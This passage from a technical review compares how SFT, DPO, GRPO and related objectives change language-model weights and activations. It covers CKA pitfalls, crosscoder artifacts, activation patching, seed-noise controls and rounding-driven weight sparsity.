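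Such comparisons use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. Take the $k$ strongest output directions of each update as the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$. The singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, and their mean square is

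$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{1}{k}\,\|U_1^\top U_2\|_F^2$$

The score is 1 for identical subspaces and about $k/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. The smallest angle alone can mislead, since one shared direction makes it small even if all the others are perpendicular. A large $k$ includes weak, noisy directions, which count as much as strong ones.

Two other numbers describe how many directions an update uses:

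$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\quad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.2 and an effective rank of 2.6, so figures from papers that use different measures may not be comparable. With LoRA, both are at most the adapter's inner dimension. Neither depends on the size of the update, so a tiny update that is mostly noise can have a high effective rank.

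Linear mode connectivity tests whether two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Researchers average the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. As *BUMP* (2026) defines it, the loss barrier between models with weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ is

$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big)$$

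The definition assumes the two models have about the same loss. If one is much worse, the loss can rise all the way along the line without a hump in the middle.

Two models may compute the same thing despite a high barrier between them. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 1,225 pairs of small networks, each about 99% accurate on the same task. No pair was connected, and accuracy fell to an average of 44% at the worst point on the line between them, probably because the networks order their neurons differently.

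Models fine-tuned from one starting point rarely have a loss barrier between them, so the absence of one is weak evidence that they are the same. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models with shared early training are commonly connected, and *Flat oceans* (2026) points out that outputs can change along a path where the loss stays low. A barrier between two such models is more informative. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tuned language models that performed similarly on diagnostic tests were connected, and they tended to be disconnected from models that generalized differently.

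### Comparing activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, is the most common score for activations. Run the same $n$ prompts through both models, store one layer's activations as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

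CKA measures whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations does not change it. This invariance is useful for comparing unrelated networks, but two models with the same starting point already share coordinates, and CKA would miss a rotation between them that could be the difference of interest.

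A few unusual prompts can dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of activations, left a subset $S$ in place and moved the rest a growing distance in one direction. If $\rho\le\frac12$ is the share left in place, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

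The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. The fraction under the root is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations fill. Suppose 10,000 prompts fill about 25 dimensions and a single prompt of typical length is separated from all the others. CKA then falls toward 0.0001 × 1 × 5, or 0.0005, although the other 9,999 prompts have kept their positions relative to one another. The shift may not affect the model, because the next layer can have zero weight along the direction of the shift.

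CKA can also stay high when something important has changed. Davari and colleagues cite work in which removing low-variance components made linear probes much less accurate but barely changed CKA. Language models are prone to this problem because activations in a few dimensions can be very large. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and in the layers with such outliers, one or two components held 50% to 90% of the variance. CKA in those layers mostly compares those components. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) addresses this by removing the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA.

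Using too few prompts inflates the CKA score. For two sets of random activations with $d$ dimensions, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$ with $n$ prompts, which is 0.98 for 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations fill fewer dimensions, so the bias is usually smaller, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that it can still be substantial. Using more prompts or a debiased version of CKA reduces the bias. Adding a different kind of measure is another safeguard. For example, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports CKA alongside the overlap between each prompt's nearest neighbors in the two models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found no measure that was consistently best across the tests it reviews.

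A linear probe is a narrower test of whether a linear classifier can read a given property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activation $h$. The probe gives the property a probability of $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labeled prompts. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so equal accuracy in two models does not show that they work alike. Fitting a new probe for each model also hides any change in the direction $w$ that best predicts the property. Researchers can detect such a change by fitting the probe on the starting model and applying it unchanged to the trained models.

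Probes require researchers to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Two SAEs are hard to compare. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. It also cites a study in which 146 features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

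Applying one SAE, trained on the base model, to every model avoids the matching problem but can miss what training changed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, such an SAE reconstructed about 94% of the variance in the base, SFT and GRPO models. But its reconstruction of the change in activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the true change for SFT and 0.26 for GRPO.

### Crosscoders and false "chat-only" features

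A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. On each input $x$, feature $j$ has one strength $f_j(x)\ge0$ that both models share, but it has a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training makes these reconstructions close to the real activations while keeping few features active. If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base decoder vector should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by a ratio of decoder norms:

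$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

A feature with a chat norm of 2 and a base norm of 0.1 has a ratio of ½(1 + 1.9/2), or 0.975. With norms of 1 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.55. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features above 0.9 as chat-only, below 0.1 as base-only, and between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

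The original 2024 crosscoder keeps features sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds $f_j(x)\,(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the loss for each feature $j$. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only even when both models have it.

One way is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. Minimizing squared error plus a penalty of 0.6 times each decoder vector's length shortens both vectors by 0.3. The chat vector keeps a length of 0.7, but the base vector shrinks to zero. The ratio rises from its true value of 0.85 to 1, and the feature's contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

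In latent decoupling, the base model's share of a concept moves to different features. The crosscoder can represent a concept with one shared feature, or with a chat-only and a base-only feature that point in the same direction and fire together. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so nothing favors the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

To find the false cases, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It calculates how much of a supposedly chat-only feature best explains the base model's activations:

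$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Computing the ratio on the reconstruction errors instead of the activations detects shrinkage, and computing it on the reconstructions detects decoupling. A feature counts as genuine if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

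The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features.

The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the $nk$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushes small decoder vectors to zero, and it discourages duplicate features because each one uses up some of the limited activations. When the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders both averaged 100 active features per input, most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were genuine. Its norm ratio also became a usable measure, correlating at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. The results were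 similar for two Llama 3 chat models and for models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an old feature that now fires in new situations. This also limits the crosscoder studies of preference training. Crosscoders do not reliably find small changes either, because a feature that fires rarely and weakly barely affects the reconstruction loss, so common shared features take the available slots.

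Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for such narrow changes. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a loss that makes the remaining features, $z_\Delta$, predict the difference between the fine-tuned activation $b$ and the base activation $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(b-a)-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

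$W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, here limited to the non-shared features. The training text includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half generated by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models receive every answer as input, which amplifies differences in how they process each other's outputs.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with a known quirk from narrow fine-tuning. Some had learned false facts, some gave misaligned answers after training on a narrow harmful dataset, one hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference from sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three features whose decoder norms were most unequal between the original and fine-tuned versions, and added or subtracted them while the model generated text. This reliably strengthened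 or weakened the trained behavior. Earlier crosscoders found no features with comparable effects, but a simpler method that works directly on activation differences did equally well.

These tests show that Delta-Crosscoder can find a change that is known to exist, but not how often it finds one between two models trained the same way. Because its loss rewards features for explaining differences, it will presumably also fit differences due to the random seed. A study of objectives would therefore have to run the same procedure on two models trained with the same objective but different seeds.

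### Testing causes with activation patching

The measures so far are correlational. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another and measures how the output changes. If $m$ is an output measure, such as the log-probability of a refusal, the share of the effect that the patch transfers is

$$\frac{m(\text{patched})-m(\text{original})}{m(\text{donor})-m(\text{original})}$$

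The donor run can use a different prompt or, for models with the same architecture, a different model.

Minder and colleagues used patching to check their features. They took the base model's activations, added selected chat features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions near the start of its answers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest norm ratios cut the divergence by 50%, and the half with the lowest cut it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the high-ratio half cut the divergence no more than the low-ratio half did.

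Patching also showed that the crosscoders missed some of the chat model's behavior. Adding all the features cut the divergence by 78% near the start of answers but by 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behavior as the features did. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate user and model turns. Part of the difference between a base and a chat model is therefore a response to formatting, and any assistant training that uses the same format could produce it.

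Patching can mislead too. The mixed activation may be one that neither model would produce. Almost any large disturbance also changes the output, so the effect needs comparing with that of a random patch of the same size. A small effect is ambiguous as well, because other components can compensate for the replaced one.

### How far apart are two runs of the same training?

Chen and colleagues measured run-to-run noise directly by repeating each training recipe several times. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with SFT, DPO and GRPO in parallel, starting from the same base model each time. The task was function calling, in which a model translates a request into a correctly formatted software command.

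To compare models, they ran 500 passages of general text through each one and applied SAEs trained on the base model at layers 14 and 22. They then recorded which features in the two layers were active together. The 10,000 strongest connections form a set $E$ for each model, and the distance between two models is

$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

The distances between runs of one recipe form its noise band. A run is outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two of those runs are from each other.

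| Recipe | Runs | Distance between runs | Distance from base model | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 20 | 0.030–0.039 | 0.057–0.064 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT, all weights | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT with LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 4 | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 4 | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
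| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 4 | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, all weights | 5 | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT with LoRA replaced about 300 of the 10,000 connections, while two SFT runs with different seeds differed in about 180. The difference between seeds is thus more than half as large as the apparent effect of SFT, but the effect beyond that is clear and repeatable. In the first four runs, the change from SFT was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between runs.

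That figure greatly overstates the statistical certainty. If training did nothing beyond what a rerun does, the base model would be like one more run, and each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Even when all $k$ runs fall outside the band, the strongest possible result is $p\le1/(k+1)$. Four runs give 1/5 at best, however large the effect. Reaching 5% takes 19 runs, and the 20 SFT runs reach 1/21.

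Every SFT run also fell outside its band on four other measures, including CKA and the plain distance between activations. A random dictionary detected the SFT change about as well as the trained SAE did, so the signature doesn't depend on the SAE's learned features, although naming the features involved does. A single feature for numbers, white space and markup received 63% of the connection weight that SFT removed but GRPO kept.

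On 4,816 new prompts, Chen and colleagues disrupted the features whose connections appeared only after SFT. The effect on the SFT model's output was 12 times that of disrupting random features by the mean, and 3.5 times by the median. If SFT had built a new mechanism, these features should also have mattered more after SFT than before, relative to features specific to the base model. They mattered less in two of the three versions of this test, and the third failed a validity check, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that SFT changed the model's mechanism.

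SFT and DPO can be compared directly, without a band. After 29 steps, the four SFT runs had moved on average 1.8 times as far from the base model as the four DPO runs, and the two ranges did not overlap. If the labels "SFT" and "DPO" made no difference, such a separation would occur at most once in 35 times. The difference is therefore unlikely to be noise, but it can't be attributed to the objective, because SFT also had a learning rate ten times higher, different data and a different dropout setting.

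DPO's result is unclear. Its distance from the base model stayed flat from 12 to 60 steps, at the edge of the noise band, so tiny shifts decide whether a run counts as outside the band. The count also depended on the hardware. In an earlier analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to all 4 as training got longer, which looked like a steadily growing effect. Chen and colleagues then discovered that they had analyzed some models on different types of GPU. Analyzing the same base model on two types of GPU gave a distance of 0.037, about as large as the distance between two training runs. They repeated the analysis on one type and withdrew the claim.

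The measure did not detect GRPO, although training raised accuracy on held-out function calls from 53% to about 89%. The GRPO models were no farther from the base model than from one another. The distances between runs were also larger than seed noise alone would produce, since the runs lasted between 100 and 300 steps and one used a different reward. These distances were measured on general text, where training on function calls may change little. When Chen and colleagues tried function-calling prompts instead, the measure was too noisy to detect even SFT.

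GRPO did change the model, moving its activations about 60% as far as SFT did. A distance test can also miss a change that every run shares. Suppose each run shifts a model by 3 units in a common direction and by 4 units in a random direction of its own, with all these directions perpendicular. Each run ends 5 units from the start, but any two runs end 5.7 units apart. Every run is therefore inside the band, even though the shared shift is real and repeatable. Comparing directions would reveal the shared shift, because the cosine between two runs' shifts would be 9/25, or 0.36, instead of zero. Researchers who wanted to claim no change would have to decide in advance how small a change counts as none and show that their measure could detect anything larger.

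Published checkpoints rarely allow even the basic test. Chen and colleagues also applied their measure to Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model with a released checkpoint for each stage. The SFT stage moved the connections by 0.33, DPO by a further 0.20, and two alternative reinforcement learning stages by 0.04 and 0.09. The two reinforcement learning models differed from each other by 0.10, so neither of their shifts stands out. Tulu 3 has only one SFT and one DPO checkpoint, so no one can say how much of the SFT and DPO shifts a rerun would reproduce.

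### The minimum controls

Comparing objectives requires repeated runs of each one. With four runs per objective, the probability that two objectives' ranges don't overlap by chance is at most 1/35, compared with 1/10 for three runs, so four is the smallest equal number that brings it below 5%. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the noise. When Chen and colleagues trained DPO twice with the same seed, code and hardware, the runs diverged after five steps. Every model should be analyzed on the same type of GPU.

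The models being compared should also be trained on the same data. To compare SFT with DPO, researchers can run SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, but they also need to check how those answers differ from the rejected ones. In the first 900 pairs that Chen and colleagues built, every preferred answer was a function call and every rejected answer was a passage of reasoning. DPO would have learned the format instead of correctness, so they rebuilt the set before training. For on-policy methods, researchers can save the sampled answers and train an offline objective on them.

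Learning rates also have to match, or cover the same range for every objective, because DPO's usual rate is well below SFT's. Training each at the other's usual rate would show whether the 1.8-fold gap comes from the loss or the learning rate.

The last control is to take every measurement on the starting model too. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO model, the most connected 1% of features received 42.9% of the connection weight, far above the 33% expected by chance, but the figure was already 42.7% in the base model. A study of the GRPO model alone could have wrongly attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning.

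## Do different objectives change the weights in different directions?

According to their formulas, SFT and DPO should change the weights in different directions from the first step. Measured weight updates do differ between the two, often by a lot. However, SFT and DPO runs usually also differ in learning rate, amount of data and who wrote the answers, and each can change an update's direction.

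### Six losses on the same math solutions

The most direct comparison comes from Nikolich and colleagues. They started every run from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. A stronger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 math problems, and an automatic checker marked each solution right or wrong. Every run trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, with the same random seed.

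SFT imitated all the solutions, including the wrong ones, and DPO used pairs of a right and a wrong solution. The other four losses are variants of SFT or GRPO:

- RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) is SFT on the correct solutions only.
- RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) is SFT with each solution weighted according to its reward.
- DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) is SFT with each token's loss multiplied by the probability the model currently gives that token, so unlikely tokens count less.
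- Offline GRPO weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem, plus 0.1.

If three of a problem's four solutions are right, offline GRPO gives each right one a weight of 0.35. The wrong one gets −0.65, which pushes its probability down. If all four are right, each gets 0.1, and the loss is a weak form of SFT.

The table compares each update with the SFT update. The angles are medians, over 144 matrices, of the principal angles between the two updates' ten strongest output directions.

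| Loss | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Effective rank (SFT: 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 7° | 36° | 16 |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8° | 40° | 16 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 19° | 76° | 15 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 27° | 85° | 16 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 55° | 90° | 24.5 |

RFT and RIFT produced nearly the same update as SFT, so removing or reweighting the wrong solutions made almost no difference, possibly because there were few of them. DPO needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and the data yielded only about 1,800 such pairs, compared with about 75,000 solutions for the other losses. SFT, RFT and RIFT might produce more distinct updates on data with more mistakes.

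Offline GRPO's update has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with SFT's, so the component perpendicular to SFT's update has 67% of the total length. This share rises from about 55% in the middle layers to 79–86% in the last five. DFT uses no rewards, yet it ended up farther from SFT than offline GRPO did, so whether a loss uses rewards is a poor guide to the direction of its update.

DPO's update was almost perpendicular to SFT's, but the two were still related. The smallest angle between their sets of ten directions was 55°, compared with roughly 80° for two random sets of ten in matrices of this size. The same pattern across losses appeared in Llama-3.2-3B.

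In a conference summary, Nikolich and colleagues called DPO "a genuinely different algorithm" and described most offline reinforcement learning for reasoning as "SFT in disguise." Both conclusions still have to pass the tests for noise and cause.

### Seeds and learning rates

When Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice with different seeds, the cosine between the two updates was 0.07 at a learning rate of 5e-7 and 0.36 at 5e-5. The low cosine between DPO and SFT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the two objectives change the weights in different directions, and the high cosines among SFT, RFT and RIFT are partly due to their shared seed.

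The seed matters this much because of how LoRA starts. In the update $BA$, the matrix $A$ begins with random values and $B$ with zeros. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the first step of plain gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W\approx-\eta\,G A^\top A$$

The output directions of this update come from $G$, which depends on the loss and the data. Its input directions are those of $G$ projected onto the 32 random directions in $A$. A new seed gives 32 different directions out of thousands, so projections of the same vector under two seeds are nearly orthogonal.

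The measurements fit this account. The strongest output directions of the two SFT seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine similarity of 0.07. Averaging the two updates barely raised the loss, so the two runs had reached essentially the same solution.

Output directions are thus the fairer comparison, and the strongest ones from SFT and DPO had an average cosine of only 0.11, even with the same seed. This difference easily exceeds SFT's noise, but DPO's noise could be larger. DPO's update is small and spread over many directions, so its strongest direction may change from seed to seed. Repeating DPO with several seeds would show whether it does.

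The cause is less certain. DPO used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate for the other losses, because it diverged at higher rates. Changing SFT's learning rate tenfold rotated its update to a cosine of about 0.55 with the original and changed its length about threefold. The learning rate therefore affects direction, but 0.55 is still far above 0.06, so it doesn't explain the gap on its own unless DPO is much more sensitive to it than SFT is.

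The difference in training data might explain the difference in weight changes. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps of SFT cover less than half of its 75,000 solutions, while 1,000 steps of DPO pass through its 1,800 pairs about 18 times. A fairer comparison would use SFT on only the correct solutions from those pairs, at DPO's learning rate and with several seeds.

### DPO stayed near the starting model

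On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the starting model solved 94.0% of 1,319 problems. The DPO model solved about as many, 93.5%, while the five models trained with other losses solved 87% to 88%, a drop of six or seven points.

The paper reports two DPO results on AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems: 30.0% and 13.3%. The starting model scored 16.7%, only one problem more than the lower DPO result.

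DPO's weight update was also about 13 times smaller than SFT's. On 100 GSM8K problems, SFT and RIFT had a CKA above 0.99 in every layer, while CKA between DPO and the other models fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the network. Nikolich and colleagues present this as a sign that DPO is different. However, a low CKA does not show which model changed, and since DPO's update was so small, the other losses may have changed those layers instead. This would be the case if the DPO model's late layers still resemble the starting model's.

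They may have done so by teaching the stronger model's way of writing. Correct AIME26 solutions had a median length of 1,100 characters after SFT and 5,100 after DPO. Computing CKA between each trained model and the starting model would test this explanation. *Capability Vectors* (AlexWortega) released 28 adapters from the project, all trained in one setup, so other researchers can run the test without training anything.

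The evidence for a loss barrier has a similar weakness. The loss in this test depends on how likely a model is to give the correct final answer immediately after the problem, with no working, so a model that writes long solutions does badly even if it solves the problem. Along the line from RIFT to DPO, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64 at the DPO model, without the hump that would indicate a barrier. The loss also rose steadily from SFT to offline GRPO, from 2.06 to 4.93, and Nikolich and colleagues took that as a sign that the two were in the same basin.

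### What changes when the model writes its own answers

Nikolich and colleagues also ran GRPO in its usual on-policy form, with the model generating eight solutions per problem during training. The resulting update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update, compared with 0.74 for offline GRPO. They conclude that on-policy sampling, not GRPO's way of weighting answers, moves the update away from SFT's direction.

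This is plausible because every offline run except DPO was trained mostly to imitate one stronger model, and those runs could share a direction because they all learned that model's style. A model that trains on its own answers has no outside style to copy. The on-policy GRPO model also kept its accuracy on GSM8K, at 93.7%.

The runs differed in more than sampling, though. The on-policy run had 600 steps, and the paper gives its learning rate as 0.000001 in one place and 0.00001 in another. The on-policy update was about a tenth the length of SFT's. Most importantly, the offline solutions came from a different model. Training offline GRPO on solutions saved from the on-policy run would remove that difference.

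On-policy runs do not share a direction either. The weight update from DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, had a cosine of −0.16 with the update from on-policy GRPO. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Sparsity Curse*, using published models with fully trained weights. They compared two pairs of math models, one pair with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair were trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, yet their updates were nearly perpendicular in every layer. Near-zero cosines are therefore normal between two reinforcement learning runs, so a near-zero cosine between DPO and SFT doesn't identify either objective.

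### SFT and the stage that follows it

In most assistants, preference training follows SFT, so the two updates add up. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared such stages in 12 published training pipelines, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first wrote each pretrained matrix as $W_0=U_0\Sigma_0V_0^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and then expressed each update in the same coordinates:

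$$P=U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

The diagonal of $P$ strengthens or weakens the matrix's existing links between input and output directions. The off-diagonal entries link an input direction to a different output direction. If the matrix is not square, a third part of the update lies outside these coordinates, in directions that the original matrix did not use.

This decomposition did not distinguish the objectives. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model, 74% of the squared length of both the SFT and the DPO update was off the diagonal and 26% was outside the coordinates. These shares depended mostly on the shapes of the matrices. The diagonal part also mattered little for performance. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had clearly improved math scores, removing it left the model within 4.3 points of the full model's score. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1,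 lost 20.3 points. A classifier could still combine patterns too weak to see in these averages.

The stages differed more clearly in how much they changed the weights. SFT changed them by 0.6% to 29% of their original length, and the next stage by 0.03% to 0.7%. In OLMo 2, SFT changed them by 7.3% and DPO by 0.2%.

The changes from the two stages were also nearly perpendicular. Qi and colleagues compared the off-diagonal parts and found cosines below 0.008 in absolute value. Even so, 9 of the 12 cosines differed from what chance would produce. Three of these were positive. The other six were negative, which suggests that the later stage slightly reversed what SFT had done.

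Pairs of models trained separately from the same base had higher cosines. Apart from one extreme case, these ranged from 0.003 to 0.146, all above chance. Cosines were 0.009 to 0.146 for pairs of one SFT and one reinforcement learning model, 0.003 to 0.037 for pairs of two reinforcement learning models, and 0.022 for the only pair of SFT models. Pairs with the same type of objective were therefore no more alike than pairs with different types, although the models' data and recipes also differed.

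The contrast with successive stages probably comes from the order of training, since after SFT, later training gains little from moving the weights farther in the same direction.

The strongest evidence against fingerprints may result from measuring weight changes from the wrong starting model. Qi and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the weight updates of an SFT model and a GRPO model trained separately on the same math problems. They conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of the update once data and compute are matched. But they measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, the assistant version of the model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had trained the two models from Qwen3-14B-Base for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Both measured updates therefore include the entire difference between the base and assistant versions,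 which could account for nearly all of the similarity.

The sizes of the updates support this explanation. The SFT and GRPO updates were 8.4% and 8.3% of the original weights' length, while most reinforcement learning from a base model changed the weights by 0.1% to 0.5%. The only other such run with a large update, at 8.1%, trained a web research agent. Qi and colleagues measured that update from Qwen3-8B-Base, but *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the run's starting model as Qwen3-8B.

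Zhu and colleagues compared the two math models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base and found that SFT had left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while GRPO had left 68.3%.

The data were not fully matched either. Huan and colleagues used the same problems for both models, but they trained the SFT model to imitate a larger model's solutions and rewarded the GRPO model for its own correct answers.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

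The gap between 18.8% and 68.3% is typical. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after training. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. Most of this difference comes from rounding, although it looks like a fingerprint that separates preference training from SFT.

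Developers usually run and publish models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. An update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight leaves its stored value unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect during GRPO training on five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

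If a weight is 0.02 and a typical step is 0.000003, the stored value changes only after the weight has moved by about 0.00008, or about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small steps can add up, but many never reach that threshold.

The learning rate determines how many weights move far enough to register as changed. SFT normally uses higher rates than reinforcement learning, and when Zhu and colleagues raised the rate for reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a similar result for training entirely in 32-bit precision. The share of unchanged weights therefore mainly measures how far the weights have moved.

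The source of the answers also affects how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on a model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. The DPO training that produced the chat model Zephyr left only about 7% unchanged, which they attribute to training on answers unlike the model's own. But the Zephyr run also had the largest update of any post-SFT stage that Qi and colleagues measured, so the size of the update can explain this result as well. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from GRPO barely changed the share of weights that stayed the same, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

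Weight updates can stay sparse even when the training samples are not very recent. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with GRPO, reusing answers for up to 32 steps before sampling new ones, and more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed unchanged at each step.

SFT and reinforcement learning also overlap in the share of weights they leave unchanged. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 47%. Sparsity therefore fails both the cause test and the recurrence test for a fingerprint.

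The locations of the changed weights depend heavily on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning models that had the same starting model but different data and algorithms. In the layer examined, among the weights that at least one model in a pair had changed, both models had changed about 58% on average, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rearranged the coordinates of a layer without changing what it computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance.

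Mukherjee and colleagues found similar overlap between DPO runs with different seeds, and between a DPO model and an on-policy one. Different training runs therefore tend to change the same weights, but the updates are nearly perpendicular, so the changes to those weights are largely unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a real difference remains after accounting for rounding. They define principal weights as the entries with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of a matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance and barely rotated the matrix's main directions, whereas SFT rotated them much more. One DPO model and one SimPO model resembled the reinforcement learning models, although both methods normally train on fixed answers.

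Rounding and update size also complicate this result. Principal weights tend to be large, and because of rounding, a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. A small update also rotates the main directions less, whatever its objective.

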